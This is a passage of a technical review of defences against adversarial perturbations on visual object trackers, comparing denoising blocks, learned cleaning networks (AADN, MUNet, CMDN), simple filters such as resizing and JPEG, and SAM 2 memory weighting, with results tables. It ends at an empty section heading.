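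Even with the noisy original added back, the output can have less noise relative to the signal than the input does. If the input is signal plus noise, $x=s+n$, the average recovers $s$ perfectly, and $W$ just multiplies by a number $w$, then the output is $(1+w)s+n$. The noise itself is unchanged, but it is smaller relative to the signal by a factor of $1+w$.

Xie and colleagues added four of these blocks to a ResNet-152, one at the end of each main stage, and trained the whole network only on perturbed images. They perturbed each training image using 30 PGD steps with a budget of 16 on the 256-level scale. The test attacks were adaptive because the attacker could compute gradients through the blocks.

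| Network, both adversarially trained | Clean accuracy | 10 PGD steps | 2,000 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| With four denoising blocks | 65.3% | 55.7% | 42.6% |

The blocks add about three points in each column. Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training, which also lowers clean accuracy below the 78.9% that the same ResNet-152 reaches with ordinary training. The gain does not seem to come from extra capacity, because blocks with the 1×1 convolution but no averaging did worse than every denoising version under white-box attack. Removing the 1×1 convolution lowered accuracy under 100 PGD steps from 45.5% to 36.8%, and without the residual connection the network failed to train.

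### Fitting the block into a tracker

In SiamRPN++, the obvious place for the denoising blocks is at the end of each ResNet stage whose features are used for matching. Placing them later, on the similarity maps, would be less promising because the false activations would already have produced false peaks.

Denoising blocks inside the shared backbone would process both the template and the search region. A block on the search side alone would protect the input that Yan and colleagues found more damaging to attack, but the tracker would then have to learn a new correspondence between denoised search features and raw template features. Pixel-level cleaning networks are easier to apply to one input alone because they output ordinary images. Wu and colleagues (2024) train separate networks for the template and the search region, and a user can install either one alone.

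Even with shared weights, the block may treat the target differently in the two crops. The search region has four times as many pixels as the template and usually much more background. The block would therefore average the target's features with different surroundings in each crop, which could make the two sets of features less alike even on clean video. Training on pairs of crops might correct this, but nobody seems to have tried it.

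Similar-looking objects are probably a bigger problem. Averaging the features of two dogs does little harm to a classifier, because both are dogs, but a tracker following one of them needs the features that distinguish it from the other. The non-local mean gives the other dog a high weight because it looks similar, and an attack that pushes the target's features towards the other dog's would raise that weight further. A tracker might need to average only over nearby positions, although local filters did less well in classifiers. Against five black-box attacks, they scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, compared with 44.1% for the blocks without averaging and 46.4% for the non-local version.

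### Purifying features in a colour-and-thermal tracker

Few defences of any kind exist for single-object trackers. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 500 papers and lists only two such defences, neither of which denoises features. The list is incomplete and omits, for example, the cleaning networks of Wu and colleagues (2024).

*Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test. The tracker combines a colour camera with a thermal one. During training, a vision-language model describes the target in words, and a small network learns to produce similar text features. Attention layers then use these text features to correct the visual features of the template and the search region. Modules at three depths of the transformer estimate how badly the features are disturbed and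 give the text more weight when the disturbance is strong. The idea is that a description like "a man in a dark shirt" stays true even when the pixels are perturbed. However, the small network also takes visual features as input, so a perturbation can still reach the text features.

Wang and colleagues report that the tracker stays close to its clean performance under perturbations of 4/255. But their scores for that setting, with both crops perturbed, are identical to the ones they list elsewhere for Gaussian noise. PGD with the same budget is much more damaging:

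| Test set | Clean success, undefended | Under PGD, undefended | Under PGD, defended | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LasHeR | 55.1 | 21.3 | 30.2 | 26% |
| RGBT234 | 59.2 | 35.0 | 43.6 | 36% |
| GTOT | 71.9 | 32.1 | 40.0 | 20% |

Even these shares may be too high. With a perturbation of only 1/255 on both crops, the defended tracker scores 63.4 on RGBT234, above the undefended tracker's score on clean input. Some of the improvement under PGD therefore probably comes from a better tracker rather than from removing noise. Wang and colleagues also do not say whether the PGD attacker computed its gradients through the purification modules.

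### A drone defence trained on features and decisions

Jia, Li and colleagues, in *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*, defend drone trackers with a U-Net, an image-to-image network that cleans the search region before the tracker receives it. They describe the defence as working at "feature and decision levels", but it adds nothing inside the tracker. Features and decisions are used only during training, when the U-Net learns to output images that the tracker processes as if they were clean.

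The feature objective compares the tracker's internal features for the clean image and the cleaned one, over $k$ chosen layers:

$$L_f\propto\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|FM_i^{\text{clean}}-FM_i^{\text{cleaned}}\big\|$$

This resembles the alignment loss used in adversarial training, except that the tracker's weights stay frozen and only the U-Net changes. The decision objective combines a score loss, which penalises differences in target and background probabilities, with a drift loss, which penalises differences in the predicted box's centre and area. A third loss compares the pixels directly.

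On validation videos, training with all three losses gave a success score of 0.497. The feature loss alone gave 0.410, the decision loss 0.358 and the pixel loss 0.344. The feature loss was the most useful of the three, perhaps because its gradient pointed in a moderately similar direction to each of the others. The gradients of the pixel and decision losses had little in common, so how clean an image looks is evidently a poor guide to whether the tracker will decide correctly.

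Jia, Li and colleagues trained the U-Net with SiamRPN++ on three attacks. CSA and Ad²Attack, which hides its perturbation in the resizing of the frame, both target the tracker's output. TAP (transferable adversarial perturbations) instead pushes the features of the perturbed image as far as it can from the clean ones. SPARK appeared only in testing. For comparison, they retrained their earlier defence, which uses only the decision loss, on the same data. On UAV123, where SiamRPN++ has a clean success score of 0.597, the results were:

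| Attack | No defence | Decision loss only | All three losses | Recovered share, decision only → all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad²Attack | 0.373 | 0.562 | 0.555 | 84% → 81% |
| CSA | 0.293 | 0.586 | 0.593 | 96% → 99% |
| SPARK | 0.424 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 80% → 78% |
| TAP | 0.357 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 53% → 72% |

The added losses make a clear difference only against TAP, where they increase the share of lost success that the U-Net recovers by between 5 percentage points (on UAVDT) and 27 (on UAVTrack112). On UAV123, the same U-Net also recovered 68% of the success lost to TAP for SiamAPN and 58% for SiamMask, two trackers it had not trained with.

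These shares are far higher than the ones for feature purification under PGD, but the tests were easier. The U-Net had trained on three of the four attacks, and Jia, Li and colleagues do not describe any attack recomputed through it. The U-Net also slowed SiamRPN++ from 40 frames per second to 12 on a drone computer, adding about 58 milliseconds per frame. Xie, Fakih and colleagues note that slower processing makes a drone more likely to lose the target it is following.

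### Robust-SAM and memory weighting in SAM 2

SAM 2 is a general model from Meta that outlines an object in a video after a user marks it in the first frame. It works well as a single-object tracker but has no fixed template. For each new frame, it uses attention to draw on a memory bank of the first frame, several recent frames, and the outlines it predicted for them. Ding, Qian and colleagues (2024) show in *SAM2Long* how errors build up in this bank. A wrong outline stored in the bank leads to wrong outlines in later frames, which are then stored too.

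In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) attack SAM 2 by pushing the target's features towards those of other regions in the scene that the model could mistake for the target. They then test two defences, recomputing the attack against each.

The feature-level defence is Robust-SAM, which Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, developed for the image model SAM. They cite the work on feature denoising as motivation, but their method adds no block. It takes the weight matrix of a convolutional layer near the end of the image encoder and splits it by singular value decomposition:

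$$W=\sum_i p_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each $v_i$ is a pattern the layer detects, $u_i$ is what it outputs in response, and the singular value $p_i$ sets the strength of that response. Training on perturbed images changes only the $p_i$, which are 512 numbers in the original SAM.

Suppose a layer has two patterns with $p_1=p_2=1$, and the clean signal has strengths (5, 1) along them while the noise has (0.2, 3). The noise is 59% as large as the signal. Lowering $p_2$ to 0.25 reduces this to about 15% and barely weakens the signal. If the noise lay along the first pattern instead, lowering $p_1$ would weaken the target's signal just as much as the noise. An attack that makes the target resemble a competing object is likely to use patterns that the tracker needs.

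Gebremedhin and colleagues applied this to the last block of SAM 2's image encoder. For training, they used a different attack to perturb examples from 5,000 videos.

For the memory-level defence, they borrowed one part of *SAM2Long*. SAM 2 gives each frame a confidence score for whether the object is present. The defence sorts the $N+1$ memory entries from least to most confident and multiplies the key of the $i$-th entry by

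$$w_i=0.75+\frac{i-1}{N}\,(1.25-0.75)$$

The key determines how much attention an entry receives. If the least and most confident entries would both have had an attention score of 2, they now get 1.5 and 2.5. The attention formula takes the exponential of these scores, so the most confident entry has about 2.7 times the influence of the least confident one. This adjustment needs no training.

The quality score Q is the average overlap between predicted and true boxes over 104 sequences of 100 frames. Without an attack, SAM 2 scores 0.836. The attacker either added the same perturbation to every frame, with a budget of 8/255, or perturbed only the first frame, with a budget of 4/255.

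| Defence | Q, every frame perturbed | Recovered share | Q, first frame perturbed | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | – | 0.076 | – |
| Memory weighting | 0.476 | 13% | 0.101 | 3% |
| Robust-SAM | 0.515 | 23% | 0.129 | 7% |
| Both | 0.532 | 27% | 0.133 | 8% |

The combined gain of 0.112 is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, 0.151, so the two defences seem to repair some of the same failures. Gebremedhin and colleagues give no clean scores for the defended models, and the defences could lower those scores considerably. In Long and colleagues' tests on clean images from SAM's own training collection, Robust-SAM lowered the overlap from 94.0% to 74.0% when the user marked the object with a box.

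Perturbing only the first frame does far more damage, even with half the budget, because that frame never leaves the memory bank. Memory weighting is poorly suited to this attack because it ranks entries by the model's confidence that an object is present, and that confidence can be high even when the model is following the wrong object. The ranking is also relative, so if every entry is corrupted, one of them still receives the highest weight. When only the first frame was perturbed, weighting reduced the share of frames where SAM 2 reported no object from 65.7% to 60.2%, but the share where it outlined something entirely off the target rose from 9.3% to 10.6%. Gebremedhin and colleagues suggest that a stronger defence may have to check whether each memory shows the right object before the model uses it.

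## Cleaning each frame before it reaches the tracker

Adversarial training, feature denoising and Robust-SAM all change the tracker's own network, so the defender needs its weights and has to train it again. Purification leaves the tracker as it is and changes the crops before they go in. If $g$ is the cleaning step, the tracker receives $g(x+\delta)$ in place of the perturbed search region $x+\delta$. The difference between that and the clean crop has two parts:

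$$g(x+\delta)-x=\underbrace{\big[g(x)-x\big]}_{\text{damage from cleaning}}+\underbrace{\big[g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big]}_{\text{leftover perturbation}}$$

A cleaner has to remove the perturbation without damaging the image of the target, since an untouched crop keeps the whole perturbation and a plain grey square removes the target too. Test scores roughly separate these two effects. The drop in score on clean video after adding a cleaner reflects the damage from cleaning, and any further drop under attack reflects the leftover perturbation.

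### Resizing, JPEG compression and diffusion

Some cleaning steps need no training for tracking. Chen and colleagues tried three of them on OTB100 with the ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++.

Resizing shrinks the image to a fraction $r$ of its width and height and then enlarges it to its original size, which loses fine detail. JPEG compression also loses fine detail, through rounding. DiffPure, a defence for image classifiers, adds random noise to the image and then runs a diffusion model, a generative network trained to turn noisy images into realistic ones step by step. The added noise is meant to drown out the perturbation so that the network removes both.

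Precision in percent came out as follows. Chen and colleagues did not run DiffPure against SPARK.

| Filter | Clean | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 32.7 | 75.9 | 47.2 | 69.8 |
| Resizing, $r=0.9$ | 86.5 | 49.3 | 80.3 | 71.6 | 83.9 |
| Resizing, $r=0.7$ | 85.9 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| Resizing, $r=0.5$ | 85.3 | 72.5 | 76.1 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Resizing, $r=0.4$ | 82.7 | 77.3 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 87.7 |
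| Resizing, $r=0.3$ | 82.7 | 80.2 | 74.9 | 83.0 | 85.4 |
| Resizing, $r=0.1$ | 69.9 | 69.0 | 63.3 | 69.1 | 72.2 |
| JPEG, quality 98 | 90.8 | 33.5 | 74.8 | 49.0 | 78.1 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 90.1 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 58.7 | 85.9 |
| DiffPure, 1 step | 87.9 | 52.3 | 78.5 | 83.5 | – |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 88.2 | 54.2 | 79.0 | 84.3 | – |

Shrinking the image to half its size recovers 68% of the precision lost to RTAA, about twice what adversarial fine-tuning recovered under the same attack. The test was easier for shrinking, however, because the attack was not designed to account for it.

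Chen and colleagues conclude that resizing has limited effect against RTAA, citing a rise in precision from 32.7 to 49.3. That result is for $r=0.9$, the mildest setting they tried. At $r=0.3$, precision reaches 80.2, only 2.5 points below its value on clean video resized the same way, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the blurring rather than the perturbation.

JPEG compression may also work better than the results suggest. Chen and colleagues stopped at quality 90, which is still light compression, and precision under RTAA rose by 5.5 points as quality fell from 92 to 90. Precision was also rising under CSA, though from a much lower level.

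Increasing DiffPure's steps from one to 50 raised precision under RTAA by only 1.9 points and left clean precision almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues kept DiffPure's other settings at their defaults, so perhaps the extra steps removed the noise more gradually without adding more of it. More noise should have changed both scores considerably, because it wipes out more of the perturbation and more of the picture. A noisier setting might do better against RTAA, but DiffPure takes 3.4 seconds per frame with 50 steps, which is far too slow for live tracking.

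No filter recovers much of the precision lost to IoU Attack. The best, resizing at $r=0.9$, recovers 28%. Part of the reason is that the attack lowers precision by only 15.5 points, so the harm a filter does to clean video can offset most of its benefit. Resizing to half size narrows the gap between clean and attacked video to 9.2 points, but it also lowers clean precision by 6.1 points, so precision under attack rises by only about 0.2 points.

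Chen and colleagues also adapted DISCO, a learned purifier that Ho and Vasconcelos designed for image classifiers. DISCO turns the image into a grid of features and uses a small network to predict each pixel's colour from the features around it, so a perturbed pixel gets a colour that fits its surroundings. DISCO reached 86.3 under RTAA, 78.6 under IoU Attack, 83.6 under CSA and 85.7 under SPARK. Its advantage over resizing is large only for RTAA. Resizing takes two lines of code and, at $r=0.4$, averages about 81 over the four attacks, compared with about 84 for DISCO.

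### Why a filter works against one attack and not another

The recovered shares of precision vary a lot from attack to attack:

| Filter | RTAA | IoU Attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing, $r=0.5$ | 68% | 1% | 83% | 75% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 57% | 8% | 26% | 75% |
| DiffPure, 50 steps | 37% | 20% | 84% | – |

JPEG does twice as well against RTAA as against CSA, and the reverse is true of DiffPure. So the attacks don't have the same order of difficulty for every filter. A filter's success probably depends on how the perturbation's pattern relates to what the filter removes.

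Blur is the easiest case to work out. Any pattern of pixel changes is a sum of ripples of different wavelengths. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies a ripple of wavelength $\lambda$ by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma=1$ pixel leaves less than 1% of the amplitude of a ripple that repeats every 2 pixels, 29% of one that repeats every 4 pixels, and 73% of one that repeats every 8. It weakens detail in the photograph by the same factors, so a blur strong enough to remove coarse perturbations also removes the detail that distinguishes the target from its surroundings.

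Resizing has a similar effect with a sharper cut-off. An image shrunk to a fraction $r$ of its size cannot hold ripples shorter than about $2/r$ original pixels, which is 2.9 pixels at $r=0.7$ and 6.7 at $r=0.3$. CSA has lost most of its effect by $r=0.7$, while precision under RTAA keeps rising until $r=0.3$ or below. This suggests that CSA depends mainly on very fine patterns, while RTAA also depends on coarser ones. That would also explain DiffPure's results if the small amount of noise DiffPure adds and removes affects only fine detail.

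JPEG doesn't work well against CSA, although by that reasoning it should. It removes detail in a different way. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed cosine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step. At quality 90, the usual step is about 3 for the coarsest brightness pattern and about 20 for the finest ones.

Suppose a perturbation changes the pixels of a smooth block by 3 brightness levels (root mean square). If the changes are random, they spread over all 64 JPEG patterns, each with a strength of about 3. If they form a regular ripple that matches one fine pattern, that pattern alone has a strength of $3\times\sqrt{64}=24$. When JPEG rounds the strengths of fine patterns to multiples of 20, each 3 becomes 0 and the 24 becomes 20. JPEG therefore erases most of the fine random changes but keeps most of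 the ripple, although both are equally strong overall.

CSA's perturbations come from a generator network, and such networks often produce regular textures. RTAA computes a separate gradient sign for every pixel value, which probably gives a more irregular pattern. This explanation fits the numbers, but Chen and colleagues did not measure the perturbations' wavelengths.

Almost any purification method weakens the SPARK attack, and even JPEG compression at quality 98 recovers 38% of the lost precision. Chen and colleagues capped SPARK's perturbation at 0.3 but did not give the scale. If the unit is brightness levels, rounding alone would destroy part of the perturbation, because software rounds pixels to whole numbers whenever it saves an image as a JPEG.

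### Blur and colour jitter under a stronger attack

Jia and colleagues (2024) tested two other simple filters against their extended version of RTAA, again on OTB100 with SiamRPN++. This attack does much more damage than the RTAA in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so the two experiments' scores are not comparable.

| Filter | Success | Recovered share | Precision | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
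| None | 0.038 | – | 0.033 | – |
| Gaussian blur | 0.340 | 46% | 0.423 | 45% |
| Colour jitter | 0.183 | 22% | 0.252 | 25% |

Colour jitter randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the frame. Its weakness is easy to see for brightness and contrast. If the filter multiplies every pixel value by $c$ and adds $b$, the result is

$$c\,(x+\delta)+b=(c\,x+b)+c\,\delta$$

The term in brackets is the clean frame under slightly different lighting, which a tracker has to handle all the time. The perturbation keeps its shape and its size relative to the contrast of the image. Changes in hue and saturation, however, mix the colour channels, which alters the pattern, and they may be responsible for much of the improvement.

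How much a filter helps also depends on the tracker. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tested colour jitter, smoothing and added Gaussian noise on multi-object trackers, under an attack on the internal records these trackers carry from frame to frame. It measured performance with HOTA, which combines how well a tracker detects objects with how well it keeps their identities apart. Each filter recovered only 9% to 10% of the lost HOTA for the tracker MOTR, but 65% to 67% for its successor, MOTRv2. The choice of filter made almost no difference for either tracker.

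The filters fail against different patterns, so it makes sense to combine them. *Towards Adversarial Defense with Multi-Stage Information Fusion* describes a defense for trackers that does this. The defense restores the image in the wavelet domain, which separates fine detail from coarse, applies a low-pass filter, and then uses non-local means. This is the same similarity-weighted averaging as in the feature denoising block, but applied to the image.

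A defender can also train the cleaning step specifically for tracking, as *Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense with Diffusion Models* (2025) does with a diffusion model called DiffDf. Its training loss has separate terms for individual pixels, the meaning of the image, and its local structure. The paper presents DiffDf as the first diffusion-based defence for tracking. Chen and colleagues had already put DiffPure in front of a tracker, but they used its default settings.

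### How AADN learns to clean a crop

Wu and colleagues (2024) clean each crop with an auxiliary adversarial defense network (AADN). It is a U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages to capture its overall content and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between the two halves to carry fine detail across. AADN takes a crop that may contain a perturbation and outputs a new crop of the same size for the tracker.

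AADN has separate networks for the template and the search region. The template network has to run only once per video, while the search region network runs on every frame.

During training, AADN passes each cleaned crop to SiamRPN++, whose weights are frozen. The loss, which Wu and colleagues call Dua-Loss, is the ordinary tracking loss with the classification and regression parts weighted equally. It compares the tracker's output on the cleaned crop with the true labels. No term compares the cleaned crop with the original unperturbed crop, so AADN can change the image in any way that helps SiamRPN++ find the target, even if the result looks unnatural.

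Each training step for the search network makes two forward passes:

1. Take a clean template and a clean search region from the training data, and add random noise $\delta^g$ of up to $\epsilon=2.5/255$ to the search region.
2. In the first forward pass, AADN cleans the noisy crop, the frozen tracker processes the result, and the loss compares its output with the labels. The gradient of this loss flows back through the tracker and AADN to the pixels.
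3. Use that gradient for a single sign step, which turns the random noise into an adversarial perturbation:

$$\delta^{\text{adv}}=\delta^g+\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

4. In the second forward pass, AADN cleans the crop with the new perturbation, and the tracker processes it again. This time the gradient updates AADN's weights.

Wu and colleagues took the procedure from a fast form of adversarial training for classifiers. They trained for ten epochs on the video dataset ImageNet VID and the photo dataset COCO.

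Two details of the procedure affect the result. First, the gradient passes through AADN, so the training perturbation targets the tracker and its defence together. AADN is therefore trained against an attacker who knows about it, though only one who takes a single step. Second, the noise and the sign step can each change a pixel by 2.5 levels, and the procedure does not clip their sum, so some pixels change by up to 5 levels, half of RTAA's budget of 10.

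The template and search networks were also trained separately. The search network was always trained with an unperturbed template, and the tracker first matched two cleaned crops at test time.

### What AADN recovers

Wu and colleagues tested AADN against CSA, DFA and IoU Attack. They first computed the attacks without taking the defence into account. In each test, AADN cleaned the crops that the attack had perturbed. The table gives the score under attack, the score with the defence, and the share of the lost score that AADN recovered.

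| Attack | Crops | OTB100, success | VOT2018, EAO | LaSOT, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSA | Template | 0.527 → 0.665 (82%) | 0.123 → 0.279 (68%) | 0.393 → 0.489 (93%) |
| CSA | Search region | 0.349 → 0.561 (61%) | 0.069 → 0.154 (30%) | 0.180 → 0.359 (57%) |
| CSA | Both | 0.324 → 0.559 (63%) | 0.073 → 0.140 (24%) | 0.168 → 0.337 (52%) |
| DFA | Template | 0.467 → 0.612 (64%) | 0.139 → 0.288 (70%) | 0.369 → 0.477 (85%) |
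| DFA | Search region | 0.336 → 0.560 (62%) | 0.071 → 0.170 (35%) | 0.161 → 0.338 (53%) |
| DFA | Both | 0.355 → 0.555 (59%) | 0.070 → 0.131 (22%) | 0.170 → 0.357 (57%) |
| IoU Attack | Search region | 0.499 → 0.618 (61%) | 0.129 → 0.265 (61%) | 0.334 → 0.386 (32%) |

AADN works best on the template, where attacks do less damage and the network has to clean only one image. In the search region, it can make a new error in every frame.

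The difference is largest on VOT2018, whose main score penalizes every lost target. Under CSA on the template, AADN lowers the robustness score from 2.145 to 0.440, so the tracker loses the target about a fifth as often. Under CSA on the search region, the score falls only from 1.147 to 0.927.

The cleaning itself causes part of this weakness. On clean VOT2018 video, the search network alone lowers the tracker's EAO from 0.352 to 0.245. If 0.245 is taken as the best score the defended tracker can reach, AADN recovers 48% of the loss under CSA on the search region instead of 30%. That limit is a little uncertain because the same defended tracker scores 0.265 under IoU Attack, higher than on clean video. Differences of 0.02 in EAO probably mean very little here.

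Wu and colleagues do not compare AADN with any other defence, but Chen and colleagues' resizing experiment allows a rough comparison because it used the same tracker and test set and applied CSA to the same crop. AADN raises precision under CSA from 49.1% to 76.6%, recovering 66% of the precision lost to the attack. Resizing at $r=0.6$ raises it from 47.2% to 86.0%, recovering 88%. Shrinking and re-enlarging the crop therefore seems to work better than the trained network against this attack.

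AADN looks much better than the filters against IoU Attack, recovering 69% of the lost precision compared with 28% for the best resizing ratio. The attack did more damage in Wu and colleagues' test, so this comparison is less exact than the one for CSA, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The biggest omissions from Wu and colleagues' tests are RTAA and SPARK. The extended form of RTAA is the strongest attack on SiamRPN++ in Jia and colleagues' comparison. An attacker could also recompute CSA, DFA or IoU Attack through AADN, which reduces how much AADN recovers under CSA and DFA.

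In 2020, Jia and colleagues published a tracking defence that estimates the perturbation while the tracker is running and subtracts it. Wu and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe their work as the first on adversarial defence specifically for object tracking, though AADN may well be the first cleaning network trained for this purpose.

### Does AADN need both losses?

To find out how much each part of the loss contributes, Wu and colleagues trained AADN again with one part at a time. They tested each version against CSA on OTB100, where the success scores were:

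| Training loss | Template | Search region | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.527 | 0.349 | 0.324 |
| Regression only | 0.639 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| Classification only | 0.657 | 0.554 | 0.550 |
| Both | 0.665 | 0.561 | 0.559 |

The combined loss scores highest in every position, but by less than 0.01 over classification loss alone. AADN recovers at least 55% of the drop in success whichever loss it is trained with, so most of the benefit depends on having a trained cleaning network rather than on which loss is used.

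The toy tracker in the section on adversarial training suggested a bigger penalty for leaving out the regression loss. In SiamRPN++, both branches depend on the same backbone features, so a network that learns to repair those features for one branch probably repairs much of what the other needs. CSA is also a lenient test of leaving out the regression loss, because half of what it does is lower the classification scores. An attack on only the regression branch would show more clearly what training on classification alone leaves exposed.

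The experiment also can't separate the effects of the loss's two uses in training. Wu and colleagues used the loss both to generate the perturbations and to score the cleaned crops, and they changed it for both at once. Training with the combined loss for the perturbations and the classification loss alone for the cleaned crops, and then the reverse, would show which use matters.

### Moving AADN to other trackers

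A cleaning network is most useful if it works with any tracker without retraining. Wu and colleagues put the search network, unchanged, in front of three other trackers and ran IoU Attack against each. The three were SiamRPN, the predecessor of SiamRPN++; SiamMask, which also outlines the target's shape; and OCEAN, which predicts boxes directly without preset anchor shapes.

| Tracker | Success, attacked | Success, defended | Gain | Precision gain |
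|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiamRPN++ (used in training) | 0.499 | 0.618 | 0.119 | 0.180 |
| SiamRPN | 0.490 | 0.517 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| SiamMask | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| OCEAN | 0.594 | 0.613 | 0.019 | 0.025 |

These gains are positive but less than a quarter of the gain on SiamRPN++, although Wu and colleagues call the transferability excellent. OCEAN may have had less to recover, as it still scored 0.594 under attack. That explanation doesn't fit SiamRPN, which the attack left slightly worse off than SiamRPN++ and whose design is the closest of the three to that of SiamRPN++.

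One possible reason is that AADN learned only from SiamRPN++'s output. It could have learned to add patterns that push this one network back towards the right answer, much as an attack pushes it away, but that would do little to help other networks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the cleaned crops no longer fall within the distribution of natural images.

Results from Jia, Li and colleagues make that explanation less convincing. Their earlier U-Net also learned from SiamRPN++'s output alone, and they applied it unchanged to two other trackers. On UAV123 under SPARK, an attack not used in its training, it raised SiamMask's success score from 0.337 to 0.551, recovering 85% of the score lost to the attack. For SiamAPN, a drone tracker, it raised the score from 0.209 to 0.534, recovering 89%.

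So a cleaner trained on one tracker's output can still work on other trackers. The choice of attack may matter more. Almost any filter removes SPARK's perturbation, so a cleaner can remove it without learning much about a particular tracker, but no general filter does well against IoU Attack. AADN recovers 61% of the success lost to IoU Attack on SiamRPN++. If it does this mainly by exploiting how that tracker responds, most of the gain would disappear on a different one. Testing AADN on SiamMask under SPARK or CSA would help settle this.

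### Predicting the perturbation with MUNet

MUNet, a denoiser from 2024, is another U-Net in front of SiamRPN++, but its output is an estimate of the perturbation. If $n(x')$ is the estimate for a suspicious crop $x'$, the tracker receives

$$\tilde{x}=x'-n(x')$$

For a clean crop, the network should then output zero everywhere, which is probably easier to learn than redrawing the whole image. The same network handles the template and the search region, and its training data includes clean crops so that it learns to leave them unchanged.

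MUNet has two versions, trained with different losses. One loss compares the pixels of the cleaned crop with those of the original, unattacked crop. The other compares the features that SiamRPN++'s backbone extracts from the two crops, much like the feature loss of Jia, Li and colleagues. The pixel version restores the image better, but the feature version restores tracking better, which agrees with their results.

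The feature version nearly undoes the attacks it was tested on. When CSA attacked both crops on OTB100, a MUNet with five pairs of shrinking and enlarging layers left SiamRPN++'s success 0.4% below its clean score and fully restored its precision. Under DFA, a version with seven pairs left success 2.5% and precision 1.8% below their clean scores, and even the smallest network, with three pairs, stayed within 5% of clean performance. On the much longer LaSOT videos, the best version was 0.6% below the clean success score under DFA and 2.2% below it under CSA.

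AADN, by comparison, leaves success about 20% below the clean score when either attack perturbs both crops on OTB100. But the comparison favors MUNet, which was trained on perturbations from the CSA and DFA generators, using 500,000 pairs of crops from the GOT-10k video dataset. AADN was trained on neither attack. The trackers that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on CSA examples had the same advantage, and it mostly disappeared under other attacks. MUNet's accuracy tests include only attacks it was trained on, so it is unclear how far its results would carry over to RTAA or SPARK.

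The same experiments included DRUNet, a general-purpose denoiser for ordinary image noise. It failed against DFA at every strength setting. A network trained only to remove random noise has not learned to single out adversarial patterns, and increasing its strength mostly removes more of the picture.

### Guiding the cleaning with the template

AADN and MUNet clean the template and the search region separately. When a perturbation blurs the distinction between a target and its background, the search region alone may not contain enough information to restore it, but the template usually does, because it shows the target close up and often comes from a frame the attacker did not perturb.

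*CMDN* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this information to defend drone trackers. It rebuilds each video frame before the tracker processes it, guided by features from both the template and the search region. It also builds on pre-trained visual representations, so the network does not have to learn everything about images from attacked video. CMDN and AADN share several authors.

Yu and colleagues report that CMDN made a drone tracker more robust on three benchmarks, including under adaptive attack, and that it also made trackers of other designs more robust. They also flew CMDN on a real drone, where it processed 27 frames per second on an onboard computer.

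If the attacker also perturbs the template, CMDN would use a corrupted image of the target to guide its restoration of every later frame. A defender could reduce this risk by first cleaning the template separately. AADN does best on the template, which needs cleaning only once per video.

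## Estimating the perturbation during tracking and subtracting it

Jia and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence that needs no training, unlike MUNet, which learns what perturbations look like from 500,000 pairs of crops. While the video runs, the defence uses the tracker's gradients to estimate the perturbation in each search region, then subtracts the estimate. They developed it alongside the RTAA attack and extended both in 2024. The defence is almost the same calculation as the attack with the sign reversed. An attacker builds a perturbation by adding gradients to the frame, so a defender might be able to remove it by subtracting them.

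### Running the attack backwards

Both the attack and the defence use a loss difference. It compares the tracker's loss under labels that the procedure treats as correct with its loss under deliberately false ones:

$$L_{\text{diff}}=\sum_{n}\Big\{\big[L_c(I_n,p_c)-L_c(I_n,p_c^*)\big]+\lambda\big[L_r(I_n,p_r)-L_r(I_n,p_r^*)\big]\Big\}$$

The sum runs over the candidates $I_n$ in the search region, $L_c$ and $L_r$ are the classification and regression losses, and the stars mark the false labels. The defence processes a frame like this:

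1. Treat the box predicted in the previous frame as the truth. Label the candidates that overlap it enough as target and the others as background, which gives $p_c$. The same box gives the regression labels $p_r$.
2. Make the same false labels as RTAA, with target and background swapped ($p_c^*$) and the box randomly shifted and rescaled ($p_r^*$).
3. Run the tracker on the search region, compute $L_{\text{diff}}$, and propagate its gradient $R$ back to the pixels.
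4. Subtract a multiple of the gradient, cutting off large values:

$$I_{m+1}=I_m-\text{Trunc}_{[-\hat\alpha,\,\hat\alpha]}(\beta R)$$

5. Repeat all of this $M$ times, with a new random box each time, and pass the result to the tracker.

Here $\beta$ scales the gradient and $\hat\alpha$ caps how far a pixel value can move in one step. The attack adds $\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(R)$ instead. (Both papers describe the attack as minimising the loss difference, but adding the gradient increases it.) The defence's budget is 5 brightness levels, half of the attack's.

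The defence also carries its estimate into the next frame. Before the steps begin on frame $t$, it applies

$$I^t_1\leftarrow I^t_1-\gamma\,\big(I^{t-1}_1-I^{t-1}_M\big)$$

The bracketed term is what the defence removed from the previous frame, and $\gamma$ sets how much of it to remove from the new frame straight away.

The defender needs the tracker's weights, and each step takes a forward and a backward pass. On SiamRPN++, the defence changes only the search region, so it doesn't remove perturbations from the template. To defend other trackers, Jia and colleagues (2024) replaced the loss with each tracker's own training loss, and dropped the regression term for RT-MDNet.

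### What the subtraction does to the scores

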